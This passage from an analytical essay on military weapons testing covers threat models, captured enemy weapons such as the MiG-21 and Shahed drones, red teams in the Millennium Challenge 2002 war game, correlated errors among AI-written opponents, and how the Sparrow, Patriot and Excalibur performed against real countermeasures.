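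The programme office is more positive, saying that the jets "perform exceptionally well against the threat for which they were designed" (Capaccio, *Declassified Pentagon F-35 study details reliability, security woes for America's costliest weapon*). This may be true, but in the notation above it is a claim about M.

The simulator was still useful because it let pilots face dense modern defences that no test range could reproduce. A defeat in it would have been a serious warning, unless the models overstated the enemy's abilities. The Pentagon also has to keep the simulator up to date. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that the simulated version of the aircraft's next software still needed validation, and that accreditation was planned for fiscal 2027.

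### What the ranges lack

Some of these weaknesses come from a lack of equipment. The fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* warns that rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated, high-fidelity models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models to test against. The earlier edition reports that the Navy had no models of the foreign radars that find targets for anti-ship missiles before launch.

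No American range had enough jammers, or enough kinds of jammer, to imitate a major power's attacks on radar, GPS and data links. The ranges also lacked instruments to record all the signals in a test. Without those recordings, engineers often cannot tell why a system performed badly and have less data to validate their simulations.

These shortages have already limited what testers can conclude. Schmidt told Congress that weak test facilities had significantly narrowed his office's assessment of a new system that protects F-15 fighters from radar-guided weapons.

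In fiscal 2025 TETRA finished more than 50 closed-loop threat models, which should help with the problem of emulators that ignore jamming. Money can buy more emulators and recorders, but knowledge of the enemy's decision rules is harder to buy. If engineers get those rules wrong, the closed-loop emulators will repeat the mistake, however many the range has.

### Recreating Ukraine's jamming

The war in Ukraine has shown what heavy jamming does to drones, and the Pentagon has tried to recreate those conditions at home. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, invited five companies to fly drones and test radios against simulated electronic attack. Most of their systems had never flown outside a laboratory. At first the systems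 struggled to stay on target and follow their routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because they were immature. Several improved before the trial ended.

Trials that interfere with GPS or communications signals are hard to arrange because they need approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and the communications regulator. The Defense Innovation Unit has set up a team, the Range Strike Group, to identify these obstacles and recommend ways around them.

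One of the team's leaders, Will Ryan, described the opponent in these tests as "a notional threat". Such a threat is probably enough for companies at this stage. If a drone gets lost as soon as GPS disappears, its makers can find that fault without knowing anything about a particular Russian jammer. A notional threat is less useful for predicting how a mature drone would fare against an operator who watches it react and then changes the jamming.

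The Pentagon has also standardised its tests of defences against drones. *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all products tested since the standards came out earlier in 2026 have had to meet the same measures of performance. Buyers can now compare products more fairly, but the ranking may still depend on the opponent. A radio-link detector could rank first against radio-controlled drones and still miss one steered through a fibre-optic cable.

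The task force in charge keeps its results in a database that staff can query in plain English. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, gave the example of a search for the best radar under $15,000 among those tested in the past ten years. Most of that decade predates the common standards, and a radar that did well in the early years may never have been tested against the kinds of drones now flying over Ukraine.

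## What do captured enemy weapons reveal, and for how long?

When examiners have a real enemy weapon, they no longer have to guess how closely a surrogate resembles it. Militaries call the study of such weapons foreign materiel exploitation, and it can show that a threat model is badly wrong. In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, defected to Japan in a MiG-25 interceptor, and American experts took the aircraft apart before its return. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spying on the MiGs* (2011) quotes Robert Clark, a former CIA officer, as saying the aircraft was "substantially less spectacular" than intelligence estimates had described. But the Soviet Union knew what it had lost, and within about two years it was building a new version, the MiG-25PD, with a different radar.

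### What examiners can learn

The parts are the easiest thing to study. Markings and date codes on chips show who made them and when, which gives the earliest date a factory could have assembled the weapon. A powerful processor shows what the weapon could compute, but not which of those computations it performs.

Sensors and radio links take more work to assess. A camera's lens and detector limit how far away it can distinguish a truck from a tank. A drone's antenna and radio limit the frequencies it can use, but they do not show which ones the enemy will choose.

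Firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips, is even harder to study. A crash may have damaged it, its makers may have encrypted it, and even a clean copy lacks the comments that explain the code. But with a working copy of the radar program that checks ten yes-or-no conditions, analysts could run all 1,024 combinations instead of guessing how it handles the ones they had never seen.

A weapon that recognises targets may also contain a trained model, usually a neural network with millions of numerical settings. With these settings, examiners can calculate the model's output for any picture, but they can't read a list of rules from them. The training data normally stay with the developer, so examiners can't look up whether the data included a tank in snow and have to find out by testing the model on such pictures.

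The hardest step is to run the whole system on test inputs and watch what it does, which requires a working specimen. Only this step comes close to measuring *h*(A, B, *e*) itself.

Even then, examiners do not know all of B. An autonomous drone's behaviour, B(*v*, *m*, *r*), depends on its software version *v*, the settings *m* that a crew loads for the mission, and any messages *r* that it receives in flight. Examiners can learn *v* from a captured drone, but that knowledge lasts only until the next update or model. If the drone has 20 on-off settings, *m* can take 2²⁰ values, or about a million. Examiners can try many of them, but they do not know which one the enemy will load for a future mission.

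### The borrowed MiG-21

The best-documented study of this kind began with another defection, when an Iraqi captain flew a MiG-21, then a front-line Soviet fighter, to Israel in August 1966. Richelson (2013), a historian of intelligence, records that Israel lent the aircraft to the United States from 23 January to 8 April 1968. According to the National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*, Israel began to receive American F-4 Phantom fighters in exchange. The US Air Force and Navy flew the MiG at Groom Lake in Nevada, under the code name Have Doughnut.

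The Air Force already knew a good deal about the MiG-21 before the test flights. By November 1965 it had translated a 265-page Soviet manual on flying the aircraft and using it in combat. The flights were therefore a check on an existing threat model, which makes them useful for judging how much a capture adds.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *HAVE DOUGHNUT-TACTICAL* (1969) lists 102 flights in under eight weeks. In some, the MiG and an American aircraft flew side by side and opened their throttles together to see which pulled ahead. In others, they fought mock battles from set starting positions, first one against one and later with up to four American aircraft.

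The results mostly agreed with the published estimates and confirmed the tactics American pilots already used. Below 15,000 feet, the MiG shook so badly above about 595 knots that its pilot could not use it as a weapon, so an American in trouble could dive and outrun it. The MiG's pilot could also see almost nothing in a 50-degree cone behind the aircraft. In a long, tight turning fight, however, the MiG would beat an F-4.

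The flights corrected some details. In subsonic turns limited by engine thrust, the MiG managed about a quarter of a g less than American charts predicted. The F-4 also beat the MiG in subsonic zooms, steep climbs that trade speed for height, although the technical data had suggested that the MiG would do better. In one comparison, the F-4 gained 4,000 feet more.

One of the most useful findings was a weakness in American equipment. The F-105 fighter-bomber carried a receiver that was supposed to warn its pilot when an enemy radar locked on. Against the real MiG radar, it gave a warning at an average of only 3.5 kilometres, when the MiG could already be close enough to fire a missile. A surrogate radar with a slightly stronger signal might have hidden this weakness.

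The study had only one MiG and no spare parts, so crews towed it to the runway to save its tyres and brakes. Planners treated every flight as possibly the last and scheduled the F-4 and F-105 first. The Americans also used a different fuel from the MiG's usual operators, and the agency thought this might explain the white puff from the engine when the afterburner lit. A pilot who learned to look for that puff might have been looking for something enemy aircraft did not produce.

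The borrowed aircraft was also an early model. The agency counted 1,793 MiG-21s in national air forces, of which 417 were that model or a close relative. The 717 it listed for the Soviet Union were all other models.

The largest gap in the tests was the enemy pilot. They could not show how skilled he would be, so the Navy advised its crews to judge a MiG-21 pilot's ability early in a fight. North Vietnamese pilots also took direction from ground controllers, and *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) describes how the controllers guided them in low behind an American formation for a single fast attack. The testers knew about such attacks from combat and imitated them, but they could not learn from the aircraft what the controllers would try next.

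A captured autonomous weapon reveals more about how the enemy makes decisions in combat than a captured MiG-21 does, because its software contains some of the decisions that a pilot would make. Examiners will find fewer of those decisions in the software if the enemy sends more of them to the weapon from the ground.

### From the test report to the cockpit

The MiG made its last test flight on 30 March 1968, but the tactical report is dated 1 August 1969, after the United States had stopped bombing North Vietnam in October 1968. Some crews probably heard the results earlier in briefings, and the services made a film, but the findings were secret. F-106 Delta Dart's *Documents Declassified for Public View in March 2000*, a history on an enthusiasts' website, says that secrecy kept the Navy from telling its combat pilots and that this helped lead to Topgun, the Navy's school for air combat.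 Angevine instead traces the school to a broad Navy review of why its fighters were doing badly.

Bedard's *Former US MiG pilot talks with 3rd Operations Group Airmen* reports that Gaillard Peck, a retired Air Force colonel, thought fighter pilots needed to fly against the MiGs themselves instead of getting written reports, partly to learn how hard the planes were to see. Some F-4 crews trained against MiG-17s before going to Vietnam in 1972, according to *Red Eagle 101 Brief* (2022), a history of the unit Peck helped to create. From 1977 to 1988, the unit offered this training regularly under the name Constant Peg.

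It is hard to show that any of this won battles. From August 1967 to February 1968, American fighters lost 18 aircraft to MiG-21s and shot down only five, so there was much to improve. The Air Force and the Navy both took part in Have Doughnut, but Angevine finds that only the Navy changed its training in time to affect its crews' performance before the war ended, which suggests that having the findings was not enough. The Navy also had better missiles and radar controllers by then, so it is hard to credit any single change.

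The claims for Constant Peg have a similar weakness. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force declassifies elite aggressor program* states that some graduates had proved themselves in combat by the time the programme closed. Peck points to more than 170 victories by F-15s and F-16s without a loss. But those pilots also had newer aircraft and often faced weaker opponents, and nobody compared them with similar pilots who had never seen a MiG. The evidence that capture improved the threat model, such as the corrected turning charts, is much stronger than the evidence that it improved results in war.

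### Drones recovered in Ukraine

Russia began attacking Ukraine with the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 in September 2022 and has since launched many thousands. Examiners in Ukraine therefore have a steady supply of specimens, unlike the team at Groom Lake, although most are wrecks. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch rather than selecting its own targets, so it has little decision software to study.

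Two of the main publishers of findings on captured weapons are Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which posts lists of components online. Both want to help governments cut off the supply of parts. Neither has much reason to publish a software weakness, because Russia could then fix it. So the public record covers the weapons' chips much better than their behaviour, though the classified record may be quite different.

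In late 2022 Conflict Armament Research traced parts in Iranian-made drones to more than 70 manufacturers. By the following summer, less than a year after the first attacks, it was examining a Russian-made version with a different airframe and a satellite navigation unit already known from other Russian drones.

The antennas that protect satellite navigation from jamming changed too. Early Russian units had four receiving elements, and by 2025 examiners were finding sixteen. In principle, an array of *n* elements can suppress interference from *n* − 1 directions, so the limit rose from three to fifteen. A threat model based on a drone from the first year would still have been roughly right about speed and size, but would have greatly understated resistance to jamming.

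Processors suited to AI came later. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a small Russian attack drone with a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The agency said the drone could navigate by comparing its camera view with stored images, and could search for and select targets by itself. That month a Ukrainian general reported the same type of module, along with a thermal camera, in a Shahed variant.

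A Jetson module and a camera in a captured drone make target recognition possible, but engineers could use the same parts just to navigate or to steady the image for a human operator. To show that the drone selects its own targets, examiners would need to recover and run its software or observe it choosing targets in flight. The published descriptions don't include test results that would let an outsider check.

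A large collection of wrecks can also mislead. Drones that reach their targets usually blow up, so examiners see more of the ones that failed. Suppose half the drones Russia launches are a new version, and examiners recover 40 per cent of the old ones but 10 per cent of the new. The new version then makes up only a fifth of the collection. The more an update helps drones reach their targets, the longer examiners may take to discover it.

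Recovered drones have at least improved the stand-ins. The American company SpektreWorks makes a target drone, the FLM 136, modelled on the Shahed-136. Its size, shape and flight make it a more realistic opponent for an interceptor such as the Blaze than the Latvian target at Sēlija was, but it may not react as the latest Russian version would. Ukraine also reports that many drones vanish from radar without hitting anything, often because of jamming, but its public figures do not show how much engineers learned from wrecks and how much from listening to radio signals.

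### What one copy can settle

Testers with a working captured weapon can repeat an encounter as often as they like and change one thing at a time, which they can't do on a battlefield. For example, they can fly an interceptor against a captured drone, update the interceptor's software and fly the same approach again. They can also check a simulator against the real system to find out whether the threat model was wrong and by how much.

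A single specimen has its own peculiarities. Peck's unit once sent a set of worn MiG-21 brakes to a workshop to be copied, and six weeks later the workshop returned a replica that reproduced the wear. Examiners with only one captured drone can similarly mistake a faulty sensor or an unusual setting for part of the standard design.

How long a finding lasts depends mostly on what the enemy must do to change it. The MiG-21's speed limit at low altitude came from its airframe, so pilots could count on it for as long as that model flew. A rule in a drone's software may be gone after the next update. (How quickly such evidence loses its value is a question for a later section.)

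A government that sends drones over enemy territory must also assume that some will come down intact. It can limit what a captured drone contains by loading sensitive settings just before launch or by leaving some decisions to a computer on the ground.

The side that holds the copy can try to hide what it has learned, so that the enemy sees no reason to change the weapon. But as the MiG-21 study showed, the people who most need the findings may then get them late. Using the findings also reveals them, because if drones that used to get through suddenly start falling to the same new countermeasure, their makers will know where to look for the weakness.

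Even so, capture solves part of the problem. If an interceptor cannot catch last year's drone, its makers have found a fault to fix without needing to know this year's software. But catching that drone every time shows only that the interceptor can beat one version, with the settings they happened to try.

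## Why do test opponents tend to resemble the side that runs the test?

Even with a captured drone on the range, someone has to decide how the enemy would use it. People who know little about an opponent tend to assume it would do what they would do themselves, a habit called mirror-imaging. Militaries try to guard against this with a red team, a group assigned to think and act as the opponent. But the team's members usually come from the same military as the people they are playing against, and learned to fight in the same schools.

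A test opponent can be weak for three reasons. The red team may lack information, such as the range of a new missile, in which case better intelligence would help. It may lack imagination, and know about the enemy's missiles and speedboats but never think of using them all at once. Or the organisers may forbid a move the team has thought of because it would stop the exercise, a problem that neither better intelligence nor cleverer people will fix.

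### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a constrained opponent is about a three-week exercise that the US Joint Forces Command ran in summer 2002. For *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) interviewed most of the senior officers involved. The exercise took two years to develop, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, some in live manoeuvres and others in linked computer simulations. Congress had ordered the exercise, and the command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that superior information and coordinated strikes would let American forces win quickly.

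The scenario was set in 2007. A blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell played the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded a red team of 90, which played an unnamed country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. A control group ran the exercise and decided the result of each clash. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, announced beforehand that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

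Van Riper had some reason to doubt it. In a game the year before, the controllers had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them.

Red also started Millennium Challenge with handicaps. Van Riper (2002) records in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that Red had to justify every capability in detail, while Blue had weapons that did not yet exist. Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned even if its first batch had arrived a year early. Red could not start significant attacks at night or interfere as Blue's ships sailed into the Gulf.

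Blue then issued an ultimatum demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that war was coming and struck first. His forces launched missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes. It overwhelmed the fleet's defences and, by Zenko's count, sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

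Blue had information suggesting an attack. According to Van Riper's report, an intelligence assessment dated 15 July described Red aircraft apparently training for a near-simultaneous missile strike on an important American ship. On 26 July Red rehearsed the attack with about two thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue.

Some of the controllers' staff made a similar mistake about Red's communications. They assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain links, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Red instead sent its most sensitive orders by courier and signalled to its aircraft with lights from the control towers. Blue's database on the enemy already included these methods, but the staff still expected Red to depend on electronics, as their own force did.

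### How the controllers took over

A retired naval officer with 30 years of experience in surface warfare assessed the damage for the red team. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they got their figures by working back from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue. Kernan told Zenko that he ordered the virtual ships refloated because he "had to do the forcible entry piece", a landing by real troops who were already waiting.

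The rules for night fighting then changed twice in two days, and the final version let Blue, but not Red, start a fight. From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to leave its air-defence radars on so that Blue could find and destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. They banned Red from firing on Blue's troop transports and twice refused it permission to use chemical weapons. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

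In August, when Blue could not gather enough troops to take four disputed islands, the controllers told Red to write a surrender for two of them. Blue's simulated sensors also failed to find Red's commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August.

### The organisers' defence

Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing that September (Kernan and Cash, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The organisers had dozens of ideas to test and only 36 hours with the real transport aircraft. In a war, commanders whose landing zone was contaminated with chemicals would wait or land elsewhere, but the troops in Millennium Challenge could do neither.

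He also questioned the attack itself. The real ships taking part had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. Blue's virtual fleet therefore sat within sight of the shore instead of over the horizon, where the Navy would normally fight. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian traffic.

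These are good reasons not to treat the loss of 19 ships as a forecast. The red team's naval expert partly checked the effect of a fault in the model. After learning that Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, he removed every hit by air-launched missiles, and the losses fell by only one ship. But that check did not correct for the fleet's position or for missiles launched from land and sea. The attack also does not show how Iran would fight, since Van Riper was an American who, as Zenko notes, set out to discredit the concepts.

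Refloating the ships was also reasonable, because organisers often reset a war game and thousands of troops were waiting to train. The problem was the command's later claim, made by Kernan to reporters, that "we did not preconceive anything." In a passage of its own final report that Zenko quotes, the command conceded that the controllers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured Blue's victory. The official record therefore supports Van Riper on the main point. The 752-page report describes the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", according to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

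Some of the results were still useful. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2003) reviewed the exercise's findings but not its design. It was impressed by how quickly a small group of specialists had turned one service's headquarters into a joint one, and by the planning tools that let commanders work together while travelling. It was less persuaded by claims about "effects-based operations", which depend on predicting how an enemy will respond, and could not tell how much the exercise had included threats to forces entering the region. The stronger findings were mostly about how Blue organised itself, so they depended much less on a realistic enemy.

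### The games before Midway

Writers on rigged war games often pair Millennium Challenge with a 1942 Japanese game. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), the Japanese side lost several carriers in the game, but umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation. A month later, Japan lost four carriers at Midway.

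The usual source for the story is *Midway*, a memoir by the Japanese naval officers Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, published in English in 1955. Their account is more modest. Okumiya, an umpire, rolled nine hits for the American bombers, enough to sink two carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was presiding, cut the hits to three, which left one carrier sunk and the other damaged. The sunken carrier later reappeared in a game about the next operations.

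Okumiya took part in the game, so his account is better than hearsay, but he and Fuchida published it after the defeat, when they had reason to blame their superiors. Historians have since shown that Fuchida was unreliable about other parts of the battle. Ugaki's ruling also looks less foolish than the legend suggests, because the bombers in the game flew from land, and in the real battle the land-based aircraft from Midway never hit the Japanese carriers. Dive bombers from American carriers sank them. The story is decent evidence that a senior officer overruled an umpire, but it does little to show that the game had predicted the defeat.

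### What an independent red team needs

A red team needs authority independent of the people whose idea it is testing. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), written by two people involved in the red teaming for Millennium Challenge, says that the staff who had developed the concepts oversaw Red, Blue and the controllers, and also ran the analysis. It compares this to students grading their own tests. Both men were on the losing side of the argument, but an outside review gives them some support. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) judged the exercise "more demonstration than experiment".

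The team also needs its own written doctrine for how this enemy fights, and control over how to interpret it, because whoever settles disputes about the doctrine decides what the enemy can do. When Van Riper asked to use nerve gas, the exercise director said it did not fit the character he was playing. Van Riper replied in his report that the profile he had been given clearly included chemical weapons if Blue invaded. The US Army had by then set up a separate office to write guidance for its opposing forces, so at least the unit under test does not write it.

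Organisers find it harder to let Red win when a Red victory would waste everyone's time. One solution is to let Red play without restrictions first, record the outcome, and then reset the game for training. They could then report the two parts separately. Anderson and Dilegge say the controllers promised to include Red's earlier results in the analysis but did not.

Finally, the results have to reach someone who can act on them. The missile defence programme had a workshop in which about half a dozen young engineers, without classified information, designed countermeasures to American defences and often built them. Several of the countermeasures worked in flight tests. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether the workshop had much effect on the programme. Other red teams there produced threats for evaluating the system, but these influenced the system less than the intelligence-based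 threats that engineers had to design against. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the command's leaders and, according to Zenko, heard nothing back. The public got a partly censored version only in 2024, after eleven years and reviews by five agencies, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

The board called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best", though it did not count how often each condition was missing. Its members said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they had served on such teams. Their best example of a good red team was a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in missile submarines since the early 1970s. It had steady funding, access to the submarines' details and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme. Its task was also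 easier in one respect, because it only had to assess what physics would allow an enemy to do.

### When the opponent is a program

Using a programmed opponent removes the influence of career concerns, but the program can still reflect its developers' assumptions. Suppose the engineers behind an interceptor also write the software for its target. They expect a drone to turn away when it detects the interceptor's radar, so they program the target to turn away and the interceptor to anticipate the turn. The interceptor then does well in every test but poorly against an enemy drone that slows down instead.

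Using a copy of the weapon as its own opponent makes this worse. If a patrol drone always stays 500 metres from other aircraft, so will its copy, and the test will never show what happens when something comes within 50. (Agents trained against copies of themselves have a related problem, which a later section covers.)

Hiring a second team helps less than one might hope. Let *p* be the chance that one team overlooks a particular enemy move, and *c* the correlation between the two teams' oversights. The chance that both overlook it is

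*p*² + *c* *p*(1 − *p*)

If each team has a 20 per cent chance of missing the move and their oversights are unrelated, both miss it 4 per cent of the time. This rises to 12 per cent if their oversights have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20 per cent if their blind spots are identical. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software for the same simple missile-defence problem. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated.

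AI can now write thousands of opponents, and some evidence suggests that this widens the range of strategies tested. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), Dharna, Lu and Clune had language models write competing programs for a simulated chase between two cars. The models tried many kinds of strategy, and the best programs beat strong ones that people had designed. This is encouraging because an interceptor chasing a drone poses a similar problem. But the programs could only make moves that the simulator allowed. If a simulator's designers leave out decoys, no AI-written opponent can use one.

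Other results suggest that different AI models share blind spots. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the red team's AI from another supplier may not make it independent.

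*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers similar evidence from simulated nuclear crises. Three models from different companies played rival leaders. Their styles differed noticeably, but none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure. Real leaders sometimes do, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A red team made up of these three models would have looked varied but left out that response.

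Newer models may do better, and testers can instruct a model to play a cautious enemy or a reckless one, but someone still has to think of the instruction. AI is probably most useful for producing many variations on ideas from people with different backgrounds, including people who have fought the opponent or grown up in its country. Testers should also record which moves the simulator and the exercise rules exclude, because generating more opponents will not reveal those moves.

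## What happened when tested weapons met real countermeasures?

Combat is the only place where a military can directly observe *h*(A, B, *e*), the result when its weapon A meets the real enemy B in wartime conditions. Combat records are usually poor because troops have more urgent tasks than measuring miss distances, but a few weapons have records good enough to compare with their earlier tests. Most of these weapons steered towards targets that people had chosen, so their records are only a partial guide to autonomous weapons.

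### The Sparrow in Vietnam

The Sparrow, an American air-to-air missile, homed in on radar echoes from its target. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a study by the Washington think tank CSBA, puts its success rate at 71 per cent in tests before the Vietnam War and 8 per cent in combat from 1965 to 1968. The success rate of the Sidewinder, a simpler heat-seeking missile, fell from 65 per cent to 15 per cent.

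The Sparrow's 8 per cent comes from 27 hits in 340 launches, according to CSBA's *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield*. The 71 per cent is harder to trace because CSBA cites Marshall Michel's 1997 history, *Clashes*, rather than a test report.

In 1968 the US Navy sent Captain Frank Ault to find out what was going wrong with its air-to-air missiles. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), which contains his findings, divides a shot into steps that must all work for it to succeed. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the success rate of the whole shot.

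| Step | Production tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile controls and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew makes no error | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot | 57% | 23% | 13% |

(The 13 per cent is higher than CSBA's 8, probably because the two sources count different firings.)

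Much of the drop in the Sparrow's success rate came before the missile faced an enemy. The rate fell by a factor of about 2.5 between the production tests and the fleet's firings at home, and by a further factor of 1.8 in combat. In combat a quarter of the missiles misfired, which had little to do with the North Vietnamese. Engineers had designed the Sparrow to launch from a rail and then adapted it to a launcher that ejected it from the aircraft.

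The enemy's influence appears mainly in the crews' results, which dropped from 96 to 68 per cent. These results include shots taken from outside the ranges and angles at which the missile could work. The designers had expected a large bomber flying high and straight, but North Vietnamese pilots flew small fighters low and turned hard. The Sparrow also took about 5.2 seconds to prepare and launch. A MiG flying at 250 metres per second covers 1.3 kilometres in that time, so a good shot could become hopeless before the missile left the aircraft.

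The Sparrow was slow to improve. The Navy planned to start converting its Sparrows to a version for close combat in April 1969, but Ault's team warned that a true dogfight missile would need a new design. The Sparrow's success rate was still only 11 per cent in 1972 and 1973. According to the U.S. Air Force, modest wartime changes to its missiles did not improve results significantly. By CSBA's count, later Sparrows reached 51 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War, though they were also used against a different opponent, Iraqi pilots.

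### Patriot against Iraqi missiles

The American air-defence system Patriot is the closest of these weapons to being autonomous, because it can engage incoming missiles automatically while an operator supervises. Engineers had built it to shoot down aircraft, and the Army had only recently adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles. Its short test record against them provides no success rate that can be compared with the Sparrow's.

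In early 1991 Iraq launched 86 Scud missile strikes on Saudi Arabia and Israel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Iraqi engineers had lengthened the missiles' fuel sections for extra range. The modified missiles often broke apart as they fell back into the atmosphere, which made the warheads swerve. The debris also acted as decoys by giving Patriot's radar several objects to follow, though Iraq probably did not intend this.

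Early on, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the American forces in the Gulf War, said Patriot had succeeded 33 times out of 33, and President Bush said 41 out of 42. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that the Army later reduced its claimed success rate from more than 80 per cent to 70 in Saudi Arabia, and from 50 per cent to 40 in Israel.

Even the 70 per cent figure was poorly supported. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, examined two documents behind such a claim by Patriot's project manager and found that neither supported it. One covered only a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. It counted a Scud as destroyed unless someone had found warhead damage on the ground, so a warhead that Patriot missed counted as a success if it fell in empty desert.

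In about 9 per cent of Patriot engagements, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud. It found weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving proof, so the 9 per cent is not a success rate. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service thought the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only one warhead kill.

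Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, argued that Patriot had destroyed no warheads. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) notes that he relied heavily on 140 videos made by television crews. Such videos are weak evidence about near misses, because two missiles closing at 3 kilometres a second get about 100 metres closer between the frames of a broadcast camera, and Patriot had to explode within a few metres of a Scud. The videos are better evidence of warheads exploding on the ground. Patriot almost certainly did much worse than the Army first claimed, but the Army had not collected the data needed to show how much worse. It installed six new versions of Patriot's anti-missile software during the crisis and the war, and could hardly have known whether any of them helped.

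Patriot's deadliest failure involved no countermeasure. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the computer ran, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours. Testers could have found this fault by leaving the computer on for a week. Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second, a fraction that a binary computer cannot store exactly, so each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. Over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, the error grew to about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 metres.

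### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

Excalibur artillery shells, JDAM bombs and the ground-launched small diameter bomb steer towards coordinates. Each weapon estimates its position with motion sensors and corrects the estimate using satellite signals. A jammer can stop the corrections by drowning out those signals, or make them wrong by sending false ones.

The most dramatic figures for Excalibur come from *Too Critical to Fail* (2024), a written statement to Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Patt put the shells' hit rate at 70 per cent when Ukraine first used them and 6 per cent after six weeks. Patt credits Jack Watling, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, in a footnote that names no document. At the hearing, however, Patt said that the fall took "a matter of a few months", according to Defense One's *Today’s battles happen at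 the pace of software* (2024).

Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post show a slower decline. The newspaper reported that more than half the shells hit their targets in early 2023 and fewer than 10 per cent did some months later. According to Kyiv Post, The New York Times reported that the data covered nearly 3,000 shells and that the hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August. Patt's figure of 6 per cent may well come from the same source, but his starting rate of 70 per cent and six-week decline do not fit these data and are less reliable.

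The 6 per cent figure is also uncertain. Observers judged hits by eye, and according to the assessment, troops fired far fewer shells in the later months and nobody saw where many of them landed. If observers watched 50 of every 100 shells and saw 3 hits, the observed rate would be 6 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 53 per cent, depending on how many of the other 50 hit. The reported costs do not quite match the hit rates either. The cost of each successful strike rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, but the fall in the hit rate implies a roughly ninefold rise.

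Jamming may not explain the whole decline. Kyiv Post points out that crews would also have missed if they skipped steps in programming the shells or had the wrong coordinates. Guided shells from other countries became less effective too, including some that do not use GPS. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the New York Times story, quotes two commanders who had depended on the weapons and said the Ukrainian military had stopped using them. The United States then stopped sending Excalibur, so no fix for these shells came in time to help.

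The specification for the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, allowed for jamming. It called for half the bombs to land within 5 metres of the target with GPS and within 30 metres without it, provided the flight lasted no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft had given the bomb an accurate starting position. Ukraine began using JDAMs in February 2023, and within weeks some were missing by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres.

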